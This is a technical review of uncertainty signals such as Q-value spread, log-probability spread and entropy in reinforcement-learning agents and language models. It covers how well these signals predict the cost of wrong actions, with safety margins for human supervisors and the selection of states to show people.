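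The Q-values in the two identities differ. In the update that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, a Q-value includes only future reward. In full maximum-entropy learning, it also includes future entropy bonuses, because they are part of the return the agent maximises, as *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) explains. The agent can therefore strongly prefer one action even when the choice doesn't affect its reward.

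Suppose two doors lead to the same reward in the same time. One opens onto a corridor where only one move is sensible at each of ten steps, and the other onto a hall where four moves are equally good at each of ten steps. The agent gains log 4, or 1.39 nats, of entropy at every step in the hall and almost none in the corridor. With γ = 0.99, the log-likelihood of choosing the hall is about 13 nats higher than that of choosing the corridor. Lowering α doesn't shrink this difference, because α multiplies the entropy bonus in the Q-value and divides the Q-value in the identity.

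### Preference without stakes

Ordinary policy-gradient methods such as A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train mainly for reward, with at most a small entropy bonus. Without that bonus, the best policy in any state with a single best action gives that action a probability of 1, whether the value gap is 0.001 or 1.75, so the log-probability spread has no finite limit and keeps growing as long as training continues.

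Its growth is easy to calculate in the setting of *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), which has one state, a fixed reward for each action and a softmax policy with one adjustable logit per action. Take two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, start with equal probabilities, and follow the exact gradient in small steps. Let T be the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The log-probability spread d then satisfies

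d + (e^d − e^(−d))/2 = Δ · T

When d is large, it is close to log(2ΔT). The spread depends on the stakes and the amount of training only through their product:

| Value gap Δ | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.9 |

A trivial choice after long training can have the same spread as an important one after short training. This problem also arises within one agent at a single point in training, because the agent has practised some states far more than others. The opening position of a game, which the agent meets every time, may show a larger spread than a rare emergency. With a deep network, updates on one state also affect others, so the effect is less regular than in the table.

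A preference can arise even if both actions earn the same reward. That case falls outside the theory in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, which assumes a unique best action. But it is common in games, where several buttons may have the same effect.

Suppose an agent has two actions that both earn a reward of 1, and it learns from one sampled action at a time with a step size of 0.5. The basic policy-gradient rule raises the sampled action's logit by the product of the step size, the reward, and one minus the action's probability, and lowers the other logit by the same amount.

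The policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of its two actions. If the agent samples the left action, its logit rises by 0.25 and the other falls by 0.25, so the probability of going left becomes 0.62. The agent is now more likely to sample left again, which would raise the probability to 0.71. A third left would raise it to 0.76. The chance that the first three samples are all the same is 44%, compared with 25% for a fair coin.

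The updates cancel on average. When the probability of left is 0.62, sampling right would change the logits by more than sampling left, but it is less likely by the same ratio. Any single training run still wanders away from equal probabilities. As the probability of left approaches 0 or 1, the agent rarely samples the other action and each sample of the favoured action changes very little, so the policy tends to stay there for a long time. A standard approximation for random walks gives a typical log-probability spread of about 5 nats, or odds of roughly 150 to 1, after 10,000 updates with a smaller step size of 0.1. An exact gradient would need a real gap of 0.1 to produce the same spread in the same number of updates.

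A3C and PPO reduce this drift by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward the agent normally gets in that state. With a perfect baseline and constant rewards, the updates in this example would be zero. If rewards are random or the baseline is wrong, some noise remains and the policy can still drift. Large batches reduce the noise by averaging over many samples.

Near-deterministic policies can be hard to change. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* describes experiments with training starting from policies that already gave one action nearly all the probability.

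In that 2021 paper, the modified estimators escaped through a random walk when the rewards were noisy, but none of the methods escaped and improved without noise.

An entropy bonus makes the policy more random. In the two-action example, the exact gradient with a bonus of weight α moves the log-probability spread towards Δ/α, as the identity requires. At α = 0.01, a gap of Δ = 0.01 gives a target spread of 1 nat, which the agent can reach in reasonable time. A gap of 1.75, as in Pong with the ball close, gives a target of 175 nats, and the time needed to reach it grows roughly as e^175. Training always ends long before the spread reaches that target, so the spread in important states still depends mostly on how long the agent has trained.

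The bonus must also be strong enough to overcome the sampling noise. With two equal rewards of 1, no baseline and one sample per update, α must exceed about half the step size for the policy to spend most of its time near even odds, so at a step size of 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 would be too weak. A very large bonus, however, makes the policy act randomly even where the choice matters.

An agent can perform well and still have these faults. Grushin and colleagues' A3C agent averaged between 20 and 21 in Pong, where the maximum score is 21, but its log-probability spread appeared to understate the importance of states with values between 4 and 8. Training several agents from different random starting points can help detect drift. If the agents earn similar rewards but strongly favour different actions in the same state, their confidence there probably has little to do with how much the choice of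 action matters.

### Continuous actions

When an action is a steering angle or a motor force, the policy gives each action a probability density. Densities depend on the unit of measurement and can exceed 1, so a log-likelihood can be positive. For example, if a policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the density at the centre is 4.0 and the log-likelihood is 1.4. In degrees, the same policy has a density of 0.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.7 at the centre. Its entropy is −0.9 nats in radians and 3.2 in degrees, so a threshold on log-likelihood or entropy is meaningful only for a stated unit.

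The log-probability spread is a difference between two log-likelihoods, so it does not depend on the unit. However, a normal distribution has no lowest density, so the spread can be computed only over a restricted range of actions, and it changes with where the recommended action lies in that range. If the car can steer between −1 and 1 radian, the spread is 50 nats when the recommended angle is 0 and about 180 when it is 0.9. The policy is equally precise in both cases, and the spread is larger in the second only because the far end of the range is further from the recommended angle.

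Entropy is more useful here because, for a normal distribution, it depends only on the width. Subtracting it from the entropy of a uniform policy over the allowed range gives a value that doesn't depend on the action's unit. For the steering policy, this value is 1.6 nats whether the angle is measured in radians or degrees.

Even this version can fail if the environment changes the action before carrying it out. Many simulated robots clip actions to a permitted range, so with a limit of 1, an action of 4 becomes 1. If a steering policy samples actions with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, more than 99% of them exceed 1, and the car turns as far as it can almost every time. The entropy of the actions before clipping is 1.8 nats, compared with −0.9 for the precise steering policy above. The agent therefore collects an entropy bonus without giving up any control, and an observer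 who used entropy to judge a state's importance would overlook one where the agent almost always makes the same extreme move.

Huang and colleagues found that Q-values were more reliable in practice than policy entropy for selecting critical states, because a policy's entropy may be raised by features such as action clipping. They trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, whose entropy bonus should make policy entropy informative, so the problem can occur even under favourable conditions. A partial remedy is to measure the randomness of the executed actions by sampling actions from the policy, clipping them and counting how many fall into each part of the range.

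### Language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes only after a complete response, so researchers often want one likelihood for the whole sequence. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens, so it falls as the response gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token response about 0.00004.

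The usual correction is to average over the n tokens. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, use the average negative log-likelihood as an estimate of uncertainty, which costs almost nothing because training already computes the token probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the same average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · sum over t of log π(token t | text before it))

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. Both responses in the example have a perplexity of 1.05. But perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide uncertainty about a single decisive one. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the perplexity is only 1.03, even if that one token is the number that determines the answer.

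The spread between the most and least likely tokens is of little use when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, because nearly all of them are irrelevant to any given sentence. A related measure, self-certainty, has a milder form of the same weakness. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how far the model's distribution diverges from a uniform one, averaged over the response. This divergence gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however rarely the model uses it. It is 2.0 for the three-action policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 3.3 for (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001), although the two policies behave almost identically.

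Some training methods penalise the model for departing from a reference model, usually the one training started from. The maximum-entropy identity then applies to the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, log π − log π_ref. A common phrase can have a high likelihood under π simply because the reference model already gave it a high probability. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the share of wrong responses whose confidence has grown relative to the reference.

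Drift towards certainty is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. The standard algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Every token in a response receives the same credit, even if another wording would have led to the same answer. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. The model underwent what researchers call entropy collapse, as its average entropy per token fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with a sharp drop in the first 50 training steps.

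*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the entropy collapse by how individual updates change entropy. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one generally raises it. Likely tokens appear most often in the samples, so learning from correct responses mainly makes the model more certain of what it already tends to write. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct responses, but stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

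Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that any policy that maximises accuracy must put all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward. The policy can collapse onto one response but doesn't have to, just as the two-action policy could settle on either action when the rewards were equal.

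Ma and colleagues' measurements still show that training can make a model more overconfident. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which averages how far confidence exceeds accuracy and ignores confidence levels where it doesn't, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities. Since 0.88 would be extraordinarily high for a long chain of reasoning, the product presumably covers only a short part of each response.

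An overconfident model's likelihoods can still be useful if its correct answers tend to have higher likelihoods than its wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct response had a lower perplexity than an incorrect response to the same question. After GRPO training, the figure on AIME 2025 was 0.63 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.54 for one with 7 billion, where guessing would give 0.5. The larger model's likelihoods were therefore almost no help in identifying its correct answers. During training, the ranking got worse as accuracy improved.

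Wang and colleagues trace this to GRPO's objective. Its gradient increases the average difference in log-likelihood between correct and incorrect responses, and a few large differences can raise that average even if the incorrect response ends up more likely in other pairs. For example, three pairs with differences of 2, −0.1 and −0.1 average 0.6, although the correct response is more likely in only one of them, whereas three pairs with differences of 0.1 each average only 0.1, even though the correct response is more likely in all three.

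Their alternative gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and less to pairs it already separates well. It also ignores some responses that are likely to be lucky guesses or near misses. On AIME 2025 it raised the ranking figures to 0.78 and 0.79, with accuracy comparable to GRPO's or better. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but the method also improved the ranking on five other benchmarks, all in mathematics. Training for correct answers therefore doesn't have to destroy the link between likelihood and correctness, but anyone who relies on that link, for instance to decide when a model should ask for help, needs to check it again after each round of training.

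## Testing the signal against the measured cost of wrong actions

Researchers test whether Q-value spread and log-probability spread indicate a step's importance by making the agent take wrong actions and measuring how much reward it loses. Early tests did this only at steps where the signal was high. Grushin and colleagues later measured the loss at individual steps across nearly the whole range of signal values, which also reveals steps where the signal is low but a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

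### Spoiling only the high-signal steps

The best-known early test is in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where Lin and colleagues interfered with the decisions of A3C agents and value-based deep Q-networks (DQN) playing five Atari games. Interfering only when the signal was high, at about 25% of steps on average, reduced the reward as much as interfering at every step.

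This suggests that a minority of steps account for most of the risk, but a poor signal could produce the same result. The worst possible score in Pong is −21, so if interfering with a quarter of the steps already brings the agent down to that score, interfering with the rest cannot lower it further, even though many of those steps might be important. Interfering with a random quarter of the steps might also do a lot of damage, so a fairer comparison would be with the same number of steps chosen at random.

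*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar test to compare methods for finding important steps. Its own method trains a separate model to predict the final reward of an episode (one complete run of the task) from the episode's states and actions, then identifies the steps on which the prediction depends most. It needs no access to the agent's Q-values or action probabilities. To score each method, Guo and colleagues replaced the agent's actions with random ones at the steps the method ranked highest, and measured the drop in reward. According to Grushin and colleagues, EDGE outperformed Lin and colleagues' signal in the limited set of scenarios where Guo and colleagues compared the two. EDGE analyses whole episodes, so it cannot raise an alarm while an agent is running, but its advantage suggests that the spread between action probabilities misses or misranks some important steps.

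Neither test can find false negatives, because neither spoils any action where the signal is low. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 steps in a game matter, all equally, and a signal gives high values to 50 of these and low values to everything else. Spoiling the 50 highest-ranked steps will cause the largest drop that any 50 steps could cause. The signal therefore gets a perfect result, even though a supervisor who relied on it would miss half of the steps that matter.

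Spoiling the low-signal steps as well would help, but the experimenter can't tell from the score of a whole game which of dozens of scattered mistakes lowered it substantially. The first mistake also changes the course of the game, so later ones happen in states that the agent might never have reached on its own.

### Measuring the loss at a single step

Grushin and colleagues set out the alternative in a two-page paper and then developed it at length. Their central quantity is true criticality:

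c(t, n) = E[reward from step t on, following π] − E[reward from step t on, with n random actions first]

E stands for the expected value, and both rewards are discounted totals up to the end of the episode. After the n random actions, the agent returns to its policy. The random actions include the one the policy would have chosen, so with three actions available, a third of the "mistakes" change nothing. Setting n above 1 includes the damage from repeated mistakes, which a Q-value does not include.

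The loss is measured in units of the task's reward, which makes it easier to interpret than a spread in nats. Grushin and colleagues considered leaving out discounting so that the loss in a game would be in points. They kept discounting so that an agent trained to maximise discounted reward would be judged on that same quantity.

An exact calculation is usually impossible. With six actions and n = 8 there are about 1.7 million possible sequences, so the method relies on sampling:

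1. Run the agent to step t and save the state of the game.
2. Let the agent continue with its own policy for h steps, and record the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, return control to the policy, and record the discounted reward over the same h steps.
4. Repeat the third step until the average is precise enough, then subtract that average from the reward recorded in the second step.

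This requires a simulator, so it cannot be done on a real truck in traffic. If the simulator cannot save its state but always responds to the same actions in the same way, the experimenter can replay the episode from the beginning each time. If it responds with some randomness but can save its state, the experimenter needs to repeat the undisturbed run as well. The method fails if the simulator is random and cannot save its state.

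Stopping each trial after h steps avoids having to play it to the end. If a disturbance changes the expected reward by the same amount at every later step, stopping after h steps misses a fraction γ^h of the total loss. To keep that fraction at or below 1%, h must be at least log(0.01)/log(γ), which is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999, rounded up. The assumption of a constant effect is crude, since losing a ship may have no further effect on the reward for a while and then reduce it greatly at the end of the game. But with γ = 0.99, a reward 459 steps away is discounted to about 1% of its original value, so a delayed loss has to be very large to matter.

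The number of trials depends on how much their results vary. After each trial, the program computes

t · (standard deviation of the losses) / √(number of trials)

where t is a constant from Student's t-distribution, close to 2 for 95% confidence. It stops when this falls to 0.2 or below, after at least 10 trials. If the random actions cost a full point in half of the trials and nothing in the rest, the program needs just under 30 trials. If the losses have a standard deviation of 5, it needs about 2,400. A margin of error of 0.2 is a fifth of a point in Pong, so differences much smaller than that mean little.

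The stopping rule assumes that losses follow a normal distribution, and it can fail badly when large losses are rare. Suppose that one of nine actions loses 9 points and the other eight lose nothing, so the true criticality for n = 1 is 1.0. There is a 31% chance that ten random trials all miss the harmful action. If they do, the measured standard deviation is zero, so the program stops and records a true criticality of 0. Requiring 50 trials reduces that chance to 0.3%.

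The undisturbed run is another source of error. Grushin and colleagues ran it only once per sampled step because both of their games are deterministic. But APE-X's Q-values are noisy, so the agent may not play the same continuation twice. The stopping rule does not account for this because it measures only variation among the disturbed trials.

### From measured losses to a safety margin

True criticality takes too long to compute while an agent is running. Grushin and colleagues therefore measured it in advance at many steps, recorded the signal at the same steps, and built a table that converts a signal value into a safety margin.

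They took one step from each of 1,000 episodes. In 500 episodes they chose the step at random, excluding the last 32 steps. Most steps have a very low signal, so random choices alone would yield few high values. In the other 500 episodes they chose the step whose signal was furthest from the nearest value already collected. If the earlier values were 1, 4 and 9 and a new episode offered 4.5 and 7, the program would choose 7, because it is 2 away from its nearest neighbour and 4.5 is only 0.5 away. The evenly spread samples show how often a high signal is a false positive. The random ones provide many low-signal steps, where false negatives can occur.

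At each chosen step they measured true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They then discarded the 5% of samples with the highest signals, because those samples were too sparse to give reliable results.

For each n, the remaining 950 points were plotted with the signal on the horizontal axis and the measured loss on the vertical axis. A kernel density estimate turns these points into a smooth surface by replacing each one with a small bell-shaped hill and adding the hills up. Each hill's width along an axis was about a third of the standard deviation of the data on that axis. A vertical slice through the surface at one signal value gives an estimated distribution of losses, and about 95% of steps with that signal value should have losses no higher than its 95th percentile. Where this percentile fell as the signal rose, Grushin and colleagues raised it to the previous level, so that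 a higher signal could never produce a larger margin.

The safety margin is the largest tested number of random actions, n, for which the 95th percentile stays within the tolerance at that n and at every smaller tested n. For example, if at some signal value the 95th percentiles were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for n = 1, 2 and 4, and the tolerance were 0.5, the margin would be 2, because the percentile first exceeds the tolerance at n = 4.

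The table contains no measurement for n = 3, and this gap can cause an error in either direction:

| n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 (not measured) | n = 4 | Margin from the table | Margin with n = 3 included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, the loss at n = 8 exceeds the tolerance. The first error makes the supervisor a little too cautious. The second is dangerous because the table allows four random actions when three would cause too large a loss. It can happen only if the loss sometimes falls as n grows. This seems unlikely, but it happened in one of the experiments.

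The 95% figure applies to the average loss in a state, not the loss from any particular mistake, because true criticality is an average over many random action sequences. If one of nine actions loses 4.5 points and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.5. That satisfies a tolerance of 0.5, even though one action loses nine times that much. Anyone worried about a single disaster would need a high percentile of the losses across individual trials, which the same simulations could supply.

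In their two-page paper, Grushin and colleagues suggest a 99% confidence level for users who worry about false negatives. A thousand samples are too few for that level. Grushin and colleagues later estimated that each signal value in the table is based on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 samples, so on average fewer than one of those would lie above the 99th percentile.

### Results on Pong and Beamrider

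Grushin and colleagues trained an APE-X agent and an A3C agent on each of two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. They used the Q-value spread as the uncertainty signal for APE-X and the log-probability spread for A3C. Both agents played Pong almost perfectly but reached only an intermediate level in Beamrider, a much harder game, with scores around 7,000. Collecting 1,000 samples for each of the four agent-game pairings took about a week on one desktop computer with a graphics card, and producing the margins from those samples took seconds.

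For A3C in Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect unless the signal exceeded 5. Sixteen random actions caused a noticeable loss even where the signal was only 1. So when the signal is low, the agent may be able to take one random action safely but not a long run of them.

The relationship was noisy, and Grushin and colleagues call it weak. Up to n = 4, many steps with the highest signals had a true criticality of about zero. They argue that these false positives barely affect the margins, because the 95th percentile depends on the steps with the highest true criticality. This protects the agent but can waste the supervisor's time, since a few highly critical steps can give a small margin to a signal value at which most steps are harmless. They also note that high signals are rare in normal play, which limits the number of unnecessary warnings.

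The percentiles were tested by rebuilding them from 800 of the samples, excluding the 5% with the highest signals, and measuring what share of the other 200 had a loss below the predicted limit. The target was 95%.

| Game and agent | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, APE-X | 96.0% | 96.5% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Pong, A3C | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
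| Beamrider, APE-X | 94.5% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Beamrider, A3C | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

With 200 test samples, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so even the lowest result, 93%, is compatible with the target. The limits for A3C in Pong are clearly too high. Grushin and colleagues suggest this may be because the smoothing mixes in samples with higher signals, where losses are usually larger. The resulting margins are smaller than they need to be.

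These are averages over all signal values, so they could hide a problem at high signals, where it matters most. If the limits held for 98% of 150 low-signal samples but only 86% of 50 high-signal ones, the overall figure would still be 95%. Grushin and colleagues roughly calculate that the shortfall could be 8 to 10 points at a given signal value, but they consider this calculation unreliable and prefer the test on held-out samples. Reporting the success rate separately for low, medium and high signals would show whether the limits hold in each range, although each group would be small with only 200 samples in total.

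In Pong, the A3C agent's loss after four random actions also did not rise steadily with the log-probability spread. One likely cause is that the signal understates the importance of states with a spread between 4 and 8. Raising the percentiles so that they never fall as the spread increases makes the margins safe again, but it also applies the higher limit to every larger signal value, whether or not the losses in those states are as large.

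The other fault affected APE-X, whose 95th percentile was almost always lower for 32 random actions than for 16, so a tolerance that allowed 16 nearly always allowed 32. Grushin and colleagues found that the agent sometimes played badly for a while after the random actions ended and lost a second point. In some situations this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. They recommend measuring every n from 1 to 32 for such an agent. That would require over five times as many measurements, but without them there could be an undetected peak between 16 and 32.

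### Could supervising 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

A safety margin is useful to a supervisor only if it shrinks before something goes wrong. Grushin and colleagues tested this over 100 episodes of Beamrider by looking up the margin shortly before the agent lost its ship. They did not repeat the test in Pong, where the agents rarely lose a point.

| Tolerance | Agent | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
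|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

They conclude that margins shrink as the agent approaches destruction and are much lower than average. This is true of A3C at all three distances, but of APE-X only in the last two steps. Four steps before the loss, APE-X's margin is practically the same as the average. A supervisor would also have to judge the margin against its usual level rather than by its absolute value, because with a tolerance of 1.0 the table gives APE-X a margin of two random actions when it is one step from destruction.

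In four of the twelve entries before a loss, the margin was identical in all 100 episodes. Some repetition is expected because margins can take only a few values. But Beamrider is also deterministic, so many episodes may have ended in nearly the same way. If so, the experiment contains fewer than 100 independent losses, and the percentages below are less certain than they appear.

One step before the loss, the uncertainty signal was among the top 5% of all values in 22% of cases for APE-X and 47% for A3C. A signal unrelated to losses would be that high in about 5% of cases, so both signals help predict losses. From the A3C figure, Grushin and colleagues infer that supervising 5% of the agent's decisions "could potentially prevent roughly half of an agent's errors".

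Nobody intervened in the experiment, so 47% is an upper limit on the share of losses that an alarm raised one step ahead at that threshold could prevent. It may be too late to save the ship when the alarm sounds. If a supervisor could save the ship in half of the flagged cases, that would prevent about 24% of losses for A3C and 11% for APE-X.

The warning is also very short. Atari agents usually choose an action every four frames, so at 60 frames a second one step lasts about 0.07 seconds. No person can understand the screen and take over in that time, although an automatic backup controller might. A3C's warning may start a little earlier, because its margins are low two and four steps before a loss, but even four steps last only about a quarter of a second. A truck that makes decisions less often would leave more time, if the signal behaved the same way there.

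A supervisor also needs to know how many alarms would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 episodes lasts 2,000 steps and ends with one loss. An alarm on the top 5% of signals then produces these numbers:

| | A3C | APE-X |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Alarms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Alarms one step before a loss | 47 | 22 |
| Other alarms | 9,953 | 9,978 |
| Losses without an alarm one step before | 53 | 78 |

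For A3C, fewer than one alarm in 200 comes immediately before a loss. Many of the others may mark real dangers that the agent handled well, so they are false only as predictions of a loss. High signals probably come in runs. If an average run lasted ten steps, the supervisor would face 1,000 separate alerts, about one in 21 of which would end in a loss. That might be acceptable when a failure could kill people and checking takes seconds. But a person who sees twenty alerts pass without a loss for each one that ends in a loss may well start ignoring them. Grushin and colleagues list a study with human teams as future work.

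### When the policy itself is wrong

True criticality compares random actions with the agent's own policy, so it can mislead when the policy chooses a bad action. For example, an agent controls a ship that can move left, stay or move right. It is about to move left into an enemy, after which it will earn nothing, while either of the other actions would let it survive and earn 6. Following the policy yields 0 and a random action yields 4 on average, so the true criticality for n = 1 is −4. By this measure, the agent has nothing to lose from a mistake, even though it needs help to avoid the enemy.

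Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They reply that an agent chooses a fatal action because a similar action worked well in similar situations. The choice mattered in those situations, so the agent learned to produce a high signal there and carries it over to the state in which its choice is wrong. In the example, the agent's Q-values might be 5 for left and 1 for the others. The spread of 4 raises an alarm, which alerts the supervisor to the danger. The alarm is a false positive when judged by true criticality, but a useful one. The small margins before losses in Beamrider support the argument.

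The argument covers only mistakes made when the agent strongly favors one action. If the agent had not detected the enemy, its Q-values for the three moves might be 5, 5 and 5. The spread would then be zero, but the agent could still move left and die. One step before the loss, 53% of A3C's signals and 78% of APE-X's were outside the top 5%. Some of these losses may have occurred because the agent did not detect the threat, while in others it may have been too late to save the ship.

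The reply also implies that making the signal a better predictor of true criticality would make its warnings worse. The improved signal would score better in the validation test, but it would be low just before the policy makes a fatal error, because true criticality is low there. The 95% limit does not protect against this either, since it concerns only the loss relative to what the policy would have earned.

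Comparing random actions with the best possible policy would remove the difficulty. In the example, the best policy earns 6 and a random action earns 4 on average, so the criticality would be 2. Grushin and colleagues rejected this definition as impractical, because finding a near-optimal policy may be harder than the original task. A stronger agent or a search through the simulator could stand in for the best policy in some games. Until someone tries this, a supervisor should test a signal against actual failures as well as against true criticality.

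### Signals that fade or peak in the wrong place

Later studies have also found mismatches between these signals and the cost of wrong actions, though with less direct measurements. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of Q-values across actions while DQN agents were learning. In some agents, the variance at dangerous places grew and then faded, while the agents continued to perform well.

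One test environment was a maze with two cliffs and a gap between them. The gap was 0.3 units high and each move covered 0.5 units, so moving up or down inside it always ended in a fall. The agent lost 1 point for a fall and earned 10 for reaching the goal. We can therefore work out the average loss from a random move in the gap without a simulation. Two of the four moves incur the penalty and forfeit the goal, so an agent that would otherwise reach the goal loses roughly 5.5 points before discounting. This loss stays the same however long the agent trains.

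Five agents reduced their random exploration on a fixed schedule, and five adjusted it according to their recent rewards. Both groups reached similar rewards after about 1,200 episodes and visited the gap about 6,000 times each. In the fixed-schedule agents, the gap stood out on a map of the variance early in training but had largely faded by the end. In the other group it remained visible. The maps are normalised, so part of the fading could be due to the variance growing elsewhere. But if the variance at the gap did fall, it became a false negative that no drop in reward would have revealed.

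The same happened on a simulated highway, where Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues built four traffic situations in which a wrong manoeuvre could cause a crash. With the fixed schedule, the variance declined in all four after roughly 1,000 episodes, but with the adaptive schedule it declined in only one. They did not measure the consequences of wrong manoeuvres in these situations, and they warn that a high variance may reflect the agent's uncertainty rather than the importance of its choice.

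They attribute the fading to a lack of varied experience in critical states. Their counts fit this only loosely, because the agents that lost the signal had chosen more evenly among the four moves, including the fatal ones, during the first 750 episodes. Forgetting is another possible explanation. A DQN learns from a store of past steps, which held 50,000 in the maze and normally discards the oldest. Once an agent stops falling off cliffs, its examples of falling eventually disappear from the store, and nothing keeps the Q-values of the fatal moves low.

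A table of safety margins applies only to the saved copy of the agent used to build it. If someone built the table while the signal at the gap was high and then kept training the agent until the signal faded, the table would give the gap a comfortable margin. Building a new table after each round of training avoids this but requires repeating the simulations.

In *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (October 2026), Ciftci, Kang and colleagues question the kind of mistake that these signals measure. They studied robots that learn by copying demonstrations, and they call a state critical if a small error in the demonstrated action could make the task fail. To estimate how critical a state is, they trained a second network to push the robot's actions off course within tight limits, together with a critic that predicts how much each push raises the chance of failure.

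Ciftci and colleagues then compared several measures along one demonstration in which a simulated robot arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. Their own measure peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A slightly crooked grip here makes the hammer fall later. The variance of the Q-values and the best-minus-average gap both missed this phase and peaked later, during contact. They explain that these two formulas average over all possible actions, most of which a trained robot would never take, and so need accurate Q-values for all of them, while their own measure needs accurate values only close to the intended action.

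One demonstration is weak evidence, and the new measure is itself a learned estimate that may be wrong. However, Ciftci and colleagues report that robots succeeded more often when training put extra weight on states that scored as critical on this measure, and that weighting by the older measures helped less. The measures may also disagree partly because they define a mistake differently, since a state can be sensitive to a random swing of the arm but tolerate a slip of a few millimetres, or the reverse. The simulation method of Grushin and colleagues could measure sensitivity to both kinds of mistake. An experimenter would run it once with fully random actions and once with small random errors added to the robot's own actions, then check which signal better predicts the loss that matters for the application.

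## Choosing which moments to show a person or to test

Someone deciding whether to use an agent cannot watch everything it does, and would learn little from most of it. Q-value spread and related formulas can pick out the few moments that deserve attention. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, liken the result to the videos that sports scouts compile from a player's games. This use requires less of the signal than a safety margin does, because only the ranking of states matters. But a false negative can do more harm, because the viewer never sees the moment.

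### From recorded runs to a short list

The procedures of Amir and Amir and of Huang and colleagues go through the same five steps.

| Step | Amir and Amir, Pac-Man | Huang and colleagues, highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Record runs | 50 games | 10,000 steps |
| Score every state | Q-value spread | Best-minus-average gap over 200 steering actions |
| Keep the top share | Five highest | Top 10%, or 1,000 states |
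| Remove near-duplicates | At least 50 states between clips | Ten clusters, one state from each |
| Show with context | Video clips of 40 states | The policy's behaviour in ten states |

The recordings should come from the finished policy, because clips from training would include exploratory moves that the agent no longer makes. They also need to be long enough to contain rare situations. If something happens once in 10,000 steps on average, a 10,000-step recording has a 37% chance of missing it.

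The scoring formula determines which kind of mistake counts. Huang and colleagues chose Q-values over policy entropy because action clipping can distort entropy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) keeps the rest of the HIGHLIGHTS procedure but ranks states by the gap between the two highest Q-values, so a single absurd action cannot make a state look important.

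The number of states to keep depends on the viewer's patience. Taking the highest-scoring few of many thousands favours states whose scores are overestimates. If 10,000 states had the same true spread and their estimates had independent normal errors with standard deviation s, the top estimate would be about 3.9s too high on average. Scoring the selected states again with a second, separately trained network would expose many of these errors.

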